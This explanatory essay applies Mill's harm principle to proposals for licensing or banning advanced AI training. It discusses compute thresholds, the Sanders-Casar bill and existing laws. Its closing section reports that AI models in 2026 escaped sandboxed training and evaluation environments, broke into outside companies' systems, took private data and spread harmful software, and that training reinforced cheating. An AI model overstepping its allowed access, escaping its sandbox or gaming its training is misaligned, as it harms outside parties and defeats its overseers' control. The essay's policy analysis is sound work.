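# The harm principle and state licensing or prohibition of advanced AI training

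## What does Mill's harm principle let a state do?

Under the harm principle, a state may use its power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to other people. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed it in *On Liberty* (1859) as a general test for laws and social pressure. He thought his contemporaries had no such test. In his view, some wanted the government to act whenever it could do some good, others would tolerate almost any evil rather than give it another task, and both sides were wrong about equally often. Mill credited his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, with considerable influence on the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that some scholars now count her as its co-author, partly because of a statistical analysis of its style.

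Proposals to control the training of advanced AI raise Mill's question of when a state may restrict liberty. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a training run is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its parameters on data. A licensing law would require developers to get permission from an authority before starting a large training run, and the authority could refuse or withdraw it. A prohibition would forbid the run to everyone, whatever precautions they took. Either law would stop people, under threat of penalty, from doing something they want to do, and Mill's account of when a state may do that goes beyond his well-known one-sentence statement of the harm principle.

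### The parts of the principle

Mill writes in *On Liberty* that "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised over any member of ...".

The power that Mill's principle limits includes both legal penalties and what he calls the moral coercion of public opinion, which worried him at least as much. He sets no limit on advice, warning, argument or entreaty. A statute that fines a developer for an unlicensed training run is an exercise of power in his sense, but an open letter asking the developer to stop is not.

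The principle protects adults "in the maturity of their faculties". Mill excludes children and, in a passage few readers would defend today, peoples he thought not yet capable of improvement through discussion. Neither exclusion applies to the people who train AI systems. Most of them work in companies, but Mill extends the same freedom to adults who join together for a purpose that harms nobody, so a firm presumably gets the same protection its members would have as individuals.

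Mill never defines harm. He writes of damage, injury and hurt, but is more definite about what does not count as harm. Distaste does not count, even a bigot's outrage at his neighbour's worship, because Mill sees no parity between a person's feeling for his own opinion and someone else's offence at his holding it. Mill also leaves people free to do things that affect others if those others give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

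Scholars disagree about how much further to narrow the idea of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* reads Mill as counting only damage to interests in which people have rights. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* rejects that reading. It argues that violating a right is enough for harm but not necessary, since Mill mentions hurtful acts that violate no right and that public opinion may punish but the law may not. The broader reading fits the text better. The disagreement hardly matters for the danger of death or injury, because both sides count death and injury as harms. Interpreters also dispute whether the state may restrain only the person who would cause the harm or anyone whose restraint would prevent it.

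The last part of the principle is what it shuts out. A person's own good, physical or moral, never justifies coercing him, and neither does other people's opinion that some course would be wise or right. Mill illustrates the point with a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to give way and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, others may warn him and must then let him cross, for only he can judge whether his errand is worth the risk. (Mill makes at least one exception to his own rule: he would not let a man sell himself into slavery.)

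Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, traces this part of the doctrine to the claim that an individual is more likely than anyone else to judge his own good correctly, and so should have authority over it. This reason doesn't apply when the danger is to someone else. The man at the bridge can judge whether his errand is worth risking his own life, but he has no special insight into whether it is worth risking his neighbour's.

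### Jurisdiction first, then expediency

Chapter IV of *On Liberty* applies the principle in two steps. The first is to ask whether a person's conduct harms the interests of others. If it does, "society has jurisdiction over it", and the second step is to ask whether interfering would promote the general welfare. If the conduct affects nobody else, or need not affect others unless they like, Mill writes that there is "no room for entertaining any such question".

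The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* points out that Mill calculates the general welfare only after somebody has shown the conduct to be harmful, so the calculation cannot itself be what makes it harmful. This order can change what the law may prohibit. Suppose that most of a town detests a small sect and would be happier, on the whole, if the law closed its chapel. Someone who began with the general welfare would have to count that dislike, and might end by closing the chapel. Mill would not reach the calculation, because nobody has shown that the sect harms anyone.

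Establishing that an activity falls within society's jurisdiction settles rather little about what the state should do. Turner describes the harm principle as dividing authority between society and the individual. Whoever holds the authority must still decide how to use it, and Turner argues that some interpreters have expected more of the principle than Mill intended.

At the start of chapter V, Mill writes that only "damage, or probability of damage", to the interests of others can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, heads his commentary on the passage "Harm to others not sufficient for coercion". Because Mill includes probability, the state need not wait for an injury, which matters for any law that acts in advance. A phrase in chapter IV, "a definite risk of damage", sounds stricter, and Mill contrasts it with "merely contingent"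 injury. He gives no figure for the probability that separates the two.

Mill's examples of harm that society should tolerate come mostly from competition. When one candidate wins a post by examination, the others are disappointed and their effort is wasted. Mill would have society intervene only against fraud, treachery or force, because everyone is better off when people compete without worrying about such losses. He treats trade the same way. Selling goods to the public is "a social act" and so falls within society's jurisdiction, and governments once fixed prices and regulated manufacture on that basis. Mill objects to these controls because goods are cheaper and better when producers and buyers are free, not because the controls invaded a protected sphere. Turner finds the same pattern in Mill's defence of free discussion, which can inflame sectarian hatred and which society could in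 principle restrict, but would be worse off for restricting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the point in terms of two claims that a reader might attribute to Mill:

- Strong sufficiency: harm to others is a conclusive justification for regulation.
- Weak sufficiency: harm to others is a *pro tanto* justification, a reason that always has some weight but that other reasons can outweigh.

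Mill accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. This makes his principle less simple than he advertised, because a legislature that has established harm still needs a second principle to decide whether to act. The encyclopedia entry also questions whether harm is necessary to justify state action, since Mill would compel people to contribute to public goods and would refuse to enforce a contract of slavery. Laws on AI training do not depend on those exceptions if they aim to protect third parties, meaning people exposed to a system's effects who neither built it nor agreed to the exposure. Supporters of such laws claim to be preventing harm to others, the one ground everyone agrees Mill allows.

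### Two grounds for leaving harmful conduct alone

In chapter I, Mill writes that there is "a *prima facie* case for punishing" anyone who hurts others. There are often good reasons not to hold the person to account, but they must arise from "the special expediencies of the case", and Mill gives two. It may be a kind of case in which the person is "on the whole likely to act better, when left to his own discretion" than under any control society could apply. Or the attempt at control may "produce other evils, greater than those which it would prevent".

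The first ground requires that a person behave better when free than he would under control, so expertise and good intentions are not enough. Mill limits this comparison to controls that society could really apply, so a supporter of regulation cannot win it by describing a perfect regulator. On the second ground, control may improve a person's conduct and still be a mistake because it does more harm elsewhere than it prevents. For example, a police force with power to search any house at will would catch more thieves, but Mill would presumably still refuse to grant that power.

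Mill's phrase about special expediencies means that an objector cannot rely on a general dislike of government. He has to explain what it is about this activity, danger or regulator that makes control the worse choice. But in chapter V Mill also calls all restraint, simply as restraint, an evil, and holds that leaving people to themselves is better when other things are equal. A law that achieves nothing therefore fails the expediency test even if it has no bad side effects, because the restraint is itself an evil and no benefit offsets it.

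Where one of the two grounds holds, the person still has a duty to others. Mill wants the person's conscience to step into "the vacant judgment seat", and he expects him to judge himself more strictly because nobody else can judge him.

A licence applies before anyone has been hurt, whereas the passage in chapter I concerns punishing someone who has already done a hurtful act. Mill also allows prevention, counting precautions against crime among the undisputed functions of government and guarding against accidents among the proper roles of public authority. But he thinks governments are far more likely to abuse the power to prevent than the power to punish, since an official can plausibly describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some offence easier. This risk of abuse is one of the evils that control may produce, and it weighs more heavily against a licence than against a penalty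 for damage done.

### Utility as the foundation

The harm principle permits a state to interfere but never by itself requires it to, because the state must still decide whether interference is expedient. If Mill concludes that a state ought to restrict some dangerous activity, his reason is utility. He explicitly forgoes any support from "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility". His conception of utility is broad. It rests on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being", so the long-run value of experiment, learning and self-development counts alongside comfort and safety. Rights still have a place in the theory. On one reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are rules that people should follow more or less without recalculating, since following them generally produces the best results.

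A rights-based liberal starts with people's rights, which the state may not override merely because total welfare would rise. *John Stuart Mill*, an essay on rival interpretations of his work, describes such rights as side-constraints, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of the greatest good. A person living next to a dangerous factory would have a claim against exposure even if enforcement were expensive, and the owner would have a claim to his property and liberty even if closing the factory would make the town better off. Before considering the costs of enforcement, this liberal has to decide which of them is in the right and how large a risk must be before it violates anybody's rights. Mill can consider those costs as soon as he has found a probability of damage.

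The jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, himself a utilitarian, also objected that nobody could legitimately derive liberal conclusions from utility. His objection is strongest against Mill's absolute protection of conduct that affects only the agent, because Mill refuses to weigh benefits against harms there. It has much less force where conduct endangers others, since Mill, like Stephen, does weigh them in those cases.

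### A factory beside a row of houses

Suppose a manufacturer keeps a large stock of blasting powder in a shed beside a row of houses. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and he wants to continue. The residents want the town to stop him.

Under Mill's principle, the town clearly has jurisdiction, because an explosion would kill people who do not work in the shed and never agreed to live with the danger. None of them has been harmed yet, but a probability of damage is enough. The town would not have jurisdiction merely because a resident thought the explosives trade immoral or feared that the owner would blow himself up. If the shed stood on an empty moor and only the owner went near it, the town could warn him but would then have to leave him alone, like the man at the bridge.

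On expediency, the owner may appeal to Mill's first ground: he understands powder better than any town clerk, and an accident would destroy his stock and might kill him. This is a serious argument if the only available control is an inspector who knows no chemistry and would order the wrong precautions. It is weaker if the most convenient place for the shed is also the most dangerous for the neighbours, because his interests then conflict with theirs, and an inspector can enforce a rule about distance without knowing chemistry.

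Some invented figures illustrate the second ground. Suppose the shed has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in any year and an explosion would kill twenty residents. The expected toll is 20/500, or 0.04 deaths a year. A rule that moves the shed half a mile away doesn't change the chance of an explosion, but it cuts the number killed to two. Expected deaths fall to 0.004 a year, though the powder must be carted farther. Suppose instead that the town bans powder storage altogether. The local quarries still need powder, so thirty quarrymen hide it in their cellars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an explosion that kills two people. Expected deaths are then 30 × 2/1,000, or 0.06 a year, which is more than before the town acted.

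On these figures, the distance rule is the best of the three options and the ban is the worst, although the town had jurisdiction to impose either. If there were five hidden cellars instead of thirty, the ban would reduce expected deaths to 0.01, which is better than doing nothing but still worse than the distance rule. Mill does no arithmetic of this kind, and besides deaths he would count the quarries' lost work and the power officials would need to search people's cellars.

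## What exactly would be licensed or banned?

Mill's two questions apply to particular acts. The town in the powder example could have controlled the factory that made the powder, the shed that stored it or the quarries that used it, and each rule would have had its own drawbacks. A legislature worried about advanced AI has a similar choice, and proposals that sound alike in the news often restrict different acts.

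### Where a state could step in

A developer goes through roughly five stages, from buying hardware to serving customers, and a state could intervene at any of them.

**Chips and data centres.** A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres with their own heavy power supply. A state can restrict the sale of the chips or the construction of the data centres. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced Senate bill S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Such a rule is fairly simple to enforce because inspectors can easily find a data centre. It is also blunt, because the same data centre may serve hospitals and retailers whose use of AI endangers nobody.

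A rule on training runs applies before the system exists, so it can prevent dangers that later rules would address too late. However, officials must judge from plans and forecasts because they cannot test a model that has not been trained.

**Testing and internal use.** Developers test a trained model, and often use it internally, before selling it. The state could require secure isolation or outside testers. So far this is voluntary at the US federal level. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a presidential order of June 2026 set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release. A rule that applied only from release would not cover accidents at this stage. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of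 an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

By the time of release, officials can examine a finished model. A developer that only sells access can withdraw it later. If the developer publishes the parameters, the model becomes open-weight, meaning anyone with the hardware can run or alter it, and no authority can recall the copies.

**Use by customers.** The state can also forbid particular uses of a model without restricting the model itself, as the European Union does with certain kinds of social scoring. This restricts developers the least, but it does not cover damage a model causes before it has any customers.

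### Training compute as a legal trigger

Most laws aimed at the most capable AI systems identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common rule of thumb estimates this at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24, just under a threshold of 10^25. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 and about 290 days to reach 10^26.

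Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a developer knows the figure before a run starts, having decided how many chips to reserve and for how long. At that point, nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. An inspector can also compare a developer's declared figure with its chip purchases and electricity use.

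Compute is still only a stand-in for capability, and a weaker one for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer training operations, such as training a small model on a large one's answers or letting a finished model do more computation on each question. A fixed threshold can also cover too much. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covers a system that is more than three years old and has had millions of users. Crossing the threshold is a reason to examine a training run more closely, but in Mill's terms it does not by itself establish a probability of damage.

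### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching American proposal is a bill from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily prohibit developing advanced AI, with a licensing system to follow the temporary ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

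The permanent prohibition covers any system that meets either of two criteria, regardless of its safety measures. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) lists these as beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and being able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

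The sponsors changed this definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September 2026, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, preserved in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The later wording is the better one to use, because the 3 September document summarised a bill that did not yet exist and the later wording matches Stan's account of the bill text.

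The earlier wording would have outlawed a system that merely equalled people at a broad range of tasks, and some developers think they have already built one. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term usually reserved for AI that equals human reasoning. A court applying the earlier definition might have had to decide whether a product already on sale was illegal. The later definition is harder to read that way because it requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains. But "most domains" is still open to dispute. For example, it is unclear whether a system that beats most people at law, chemistry and programming but cannot run a kitchen would meet the definition.

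The bill would also restrict a narrower set of capabilities. Casar described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for the department to watch for. According to the sponsors' summaries, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could sometimes keep a model after fixing it. This part of the bill could matter more than the headline ban, since a model can meet one of these descriptions long before it exceeds humans at most things.

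The temporary prohibition is instead based on training compute. It would halt work on advanced AI systems, which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Stan reports no fixed end date, so the pause's length would depend partly on how quickly Congress funded the department and the Senate confirmed its head. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. While the pause lasted, the ban on superintelligence would add few restrictions for developers training at the largest scale, because the pause would already forbid those training runs.

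*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, after the pause, developers would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary could adjust the initial threshold of 10^25 for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An advisory board of scientists would assist the department, which would also work with the State Department on international agreements with the same aims.

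Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide says the prison penalty applies to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who act recklessly. In ordinary legal usage, that means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so an executive who did so could still be liable even if she had hoped the model would turn out weaker. Wilkins also mentions ten-year bans on working in the industry. A company could forfeit assets and intellectual property tied to the violation, or face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

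### Permission to build and permission to release

News reports differ on which act would need the department's approval. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, mentions federal approval only before a developer deploys an advanced system. Wilkins describes a permit to work on advanced AI at all, and his headline refers to government permission for training.

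Both are right about part of the bill, because it requires two permissions. Stan reports that a company would need a charter from the department before it could build or sell advanced AI, and Tom's Guide likewise describes an authorisation to develop or distribute it. Once the company had a charter, the department's rules would require it to submit plans before it began development, according to Roll Call. Each model would then need its own approval before deployment.

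Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. It may not do so during the pause. Afterwards it must apply for a charter, and if the department refuses, the project ends. With a charter, it files its development plan and trains the model while the department has access to its data centre. It then submits the finished model and waits for approval before selling it. A competitor planning a run of 5 × 10^24 operations needs none of this, unless the secretary has lowered the threshold or the model shows one of the forbidden capabilities.

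So the bill requires permission before training, and the charter that gives this permission is a licence for Mill's purposes. But the charter applies to the company, and none of these accounts describes a separate approval for every training run. The department could get a similar result if its rules let it reject a development plan, or if it threatened to withdraw the charter of a company whose plan it disliked.

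### Where the bill stands

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. MeriTalk dates the introduction to 3 September, but that day *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, still called the bill "forthcoming". Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. In mid-November the two versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

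The bill still faces obstacles despite the election result. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban at the top of the new majority's agenda, but Wilkins is unsure whether more moderate Democrats will agree. President Trump could veto the bill, and he told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

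### Other proposals for licences and bans

The idea of licensing came partly from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. His written testimony suggested licensing or testing requirements for both development and release. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments and others develop safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report, and find ways to enforce the standards. It discussed licensing as one possible means of enforcement, alongside giving supervisory authorities power to act against developers who broke the rules. Its suggested standards included risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny of a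 model's behaviour and monitoring after release. Unlike the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, these proposals would have let developers who met the standards continue without interruption.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to compulsory testing in September 2025. Their bill, S. 2938 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025), covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders and Casar threshold, and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule. Developers would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and they could not deploy a covered system if they refused. They would not need permission to train, but LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes that the programme must also produce a plan for monitoring hardware and cloud computing,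 which might lead to controls at an earlier stage.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" but includes no draft law. Its signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. They use the term to mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That is a much higher threshold than exceeding human performance in most domains, so the statement would ban fewer systems than the Sanders and Casar bill. The statement also sets conditions for ending the ban, whereas the bill's ban would last until Congress repealed it.

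Mill would treat the two conditions differently. Scientific consensus on safety bears directly on whether third parties are at risk of harm. Public buy-in is harder to fit into his principle, because public dislike of a safe system would not justify coercion. Supporters might answer that buy-in represents the consent of the people superintelligence would affect, an argument Mill would at least recognise.

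British lawmakers also tried to ban superintelligent AI in September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, the same figure that Sanders and Casar use. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so it may have to give notice before the training run has finished. It doesn't have to wait for an answer before training. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine the provider and require it to restrict the model's availability or withdraw it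 from the market.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models must publish a report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up another California law, which the Los Angeles Times describes as calling for independent oversight of AI companies.

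New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and mostly follows SB 53, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Large developers must also register with the state. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text omits this ban.

The EU Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to get permission before a training run. A developer that files the right documents may train as large a model as it can afford. These laws are still coercive, since they fine developers that fail to make required disclosures, but they restrain developers far less than a charter requirement would.

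| Measure | Stage | Trigger | Main sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: permanent ban | Development and deployment | Exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | In committee, November 2026 |
| Same bill: pause, then charter and model approval | Development, then deployment | 10^25 operations, adjustable | As above, and loss of the charter | In committee, November 2026 |
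| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Testing, as a condition of deployment | More than 10^26 operations, adjustable | At least $1 million a day | Introduced 2025; no floor debate |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development | Outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | None | Public statement, October 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Notice during or after training; continuing duties | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; Commission can fine since August 2026 |
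| California SB 53 | Internal use, release and incidents | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Release and incidents | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 2027 |

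## Does training an AI system affect anyone besides its developer?

A charter requirement like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill would restrain a developer before it had sold anything or given any customer access to a model. Anyone defending such a law under Mill's harm principle has to show that training, or something that reliably comes with it, affects other people.

Opponents of licensing or prohibition can make a good case that training affects nobody but the developer. A training run is arithmetic on chips the developer owns or rents, using electricity it pays for, and it produces a file of numbers on the developer's own disks. If the developer deleted the file without using it, nobody outside the company would be worse off. Training is also a form of inquiry, because researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and the code that directs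 the run is something people write, read and argue about. Data centres make noise and use a lot of power whatever they compute, so ordinary planning rules can deal with that. On this view, harm begins when somebody uses the model, and regulation can wait until then.

### The liberties Mill protects

In chapter I of *On Liberty*, Mill protects freedom of thought on every subject, including scientific ones. He admits that publishing an opinion affects other people, but he considers publishing practically inseparable from thinking and gives it almost the same protection. He also protects people's freedom to follow their own tastes and pursuits, however foolish their neighbours find them, and to combine with one another, provided in both cases that they harm nobody else.

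Freedom of thought and discussion covers much of AI research. A researcher may believe that a certain algorithm would produce a more capable model, defend that belief at a conference and publish the algorithm. Running it for a month on 10,000 chips is different because it produces a working system. Mill writes in chapter III that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". Similarly, safety law still applies to a physicist who needs to build a new kind of reactor to find out whether it works.

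Banning some small experiments would in practice ban inquiry, because researchers test most ideas on small models first and would have little to discuss without those runs. Regulating only training runs above 10^25 operations avoids most of this problem. Open-weight models are a harder case because releasing one resembles publication. Still, the release is closer to handing out a machine than to printing an article about one, since almost everyone who downloads a model's parameters does so to run the model.

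The freedom of tastes and pursuits helps a developer less, because it covers only pursuits that don't harm others, and whether training an AI system harms others is disputed.

Mill's principle protects a company only through its members, and in chapter V he limits their freedom to combine to matters that "regard no persons but themselves". Five hundred engineers therefore have no more right to endanger outsiders than one engineer has. Mill's deeper reason for protecting people's pursuits is that people develop their abilities and character by choosing for themselves. That reason applies poorly to a company but does apply to its employees, and a ban would end work that some of them care about a great deal. Mill would count that loss against a ban, but it does not put their work beyond society's authority.

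### Production for sale

Developers train most of the largest models to sell access to them. Mill calls trade "a social act" and extends society's authority to "production for purposes of trade", though he thinks many restraints on it fail to achieve their aim. A training run intended to produce a commercial model therefore falls within society's jurisdiction before anyone buys access to the model.

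This standard is easy to meet, and even a bakery meets it. Mill accepts in principle that the state may control production to prevent adulteration, protect public health or keep workers safe in dangerous occupations. This rules out the reply that a company's preparations to sell something concern only the company, but it doesn't show that AI training is especially dangerous.

The argument from trade also doesn't cover models that nobody intends to sell, such as those a university might train for research or those companies train purely for internal use. Society would need another ground for jurisdiction over those training runs.

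Mill objects to laws that aim to make a product difficult or impossible to obtain, such as the prohibition of alcohol and some restrictions on the sale of poisons, because they infringe the liberty of the buyer rather than that of the producer or seller. A ban on advanced AI is a law of this type. The strongest complaint against it would come from people who want to use the product, such as a doctor who wants help with difficult diagnoses or a small firm that can't afford more programmers. The ban would deprive them of it even if they intended no harm to anyone. Developers tend to present a ban as an attack on their own freedom to build, but in Mill's terms they would have a better argument if they appealed to their customers' freedom.

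### Free speech, due process and the right to compute

In the United States, a developer challenging a licensing law would probably start with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect training algorithms but not a model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. Engineers write and discuss algorithms and teach them in graduate courses, whereas weights function as instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses a large model parameter by parameter.

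The distinction comes partly from *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech. The appeals court declined to extend that protection to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. The case never reached the Supreme Court, which still hasn't decided whether software is speech.

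If courts treated AI development as speech, they would judge a licence and a ban differently. Mark and Scher class a licence as an administrative prior restraint, a system that requires official permission before anyone speaks. Courts can accept one if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. An outright ban would come closer to a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show that the speech would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

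A law that classified AI research as secret would most clearly face that stricter test. Mark and Scher describe a rare case in which the government passed the test. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb, and a district court blocked publication. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court ruled on it. The government struggled to suppress an explanation even when it concerned a hydrogen bomb, but nobody in the case claimed a right to build one.

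A challenge based on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away life, liberty or property, looks weaker. Mark and Scher find no fundamental right to technological innovation in American law. Courts generally uphold economic regulation if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim, although a developer would still be entitled to fair procedure before losing a licence. Mark did most of the work as a fellow supervised by Scher, whose team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the analysis as a starting point outside its expertise. The analysis's predictions about how courts would rule therefore deserve some caution.

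Several American states have considered laws to protect computation. Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets the government restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be one the government could not serve by less restrictive means. The Act applies to permits as well as prohibitions, so a state licensing requirement for AI training would have to pass this test. James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding computational liberty in America* reads the guarantee as covering organisations as well as individuals.

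Montana's Act would not stop a federal licensing law. It binds only state and local government, and one clause says it does not affect federal law. The Act also limits its protection to computing for "lawful purposes". If Congress made it a crime to train above a certain threshold without a charter, a developer in Montana would have difficulty arguing that a training run without one was lawful.

Other states have been slower to follow. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* reports similar bills in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina. It also reports that Montana's law requires a shutdown mechanism, but the enacted text does not. The industry group NetChoice told New Hampshire legislators that the rights to speak, innovate and own property are now inseparable from the right to use technology (*New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, 2026). HB 1124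 did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

Mill's principle applies to computing as it does to any other activity. The same chips can help design a medicine or break into a bank, and private ownership of them doesn't settle whether their use affects others. Montana's law partly reflects this, since its list of compelling interests includes preventing nuisances from data-centre buildings.

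### Systems that AI models entered in 2026

Training and use are not always separate stages, which weakens the argument that training is harmless until somebody uses the model. Developers now often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The model is therefore already taking actions during training. Developers usually confine it to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but its actions could affect other people if the sandbox fails.

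OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how isolation failed while the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. The training runs began in May and June 2026. Many of the agents in these runs (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they gained access to both. Most of the damage OpenAI describes from this period was to its own systems, including an outage in early July.

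The intrusion into Hugging Face came later that month, during an OpenAI evaluation of its models' cybersecurity skills. The model chiefly responsible was one that OpenAI had built only for internal research. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. No OpenAI customers lost data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

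Training may also have contributed to the July breach. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced them. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to try similar things when tested. If so, the danger to Hugging Face began during training, before any damage occurred.

Anthropic's incidents also occurred during evaluations. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on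 15 outside systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the remaining incident, a model compromised one company's application.

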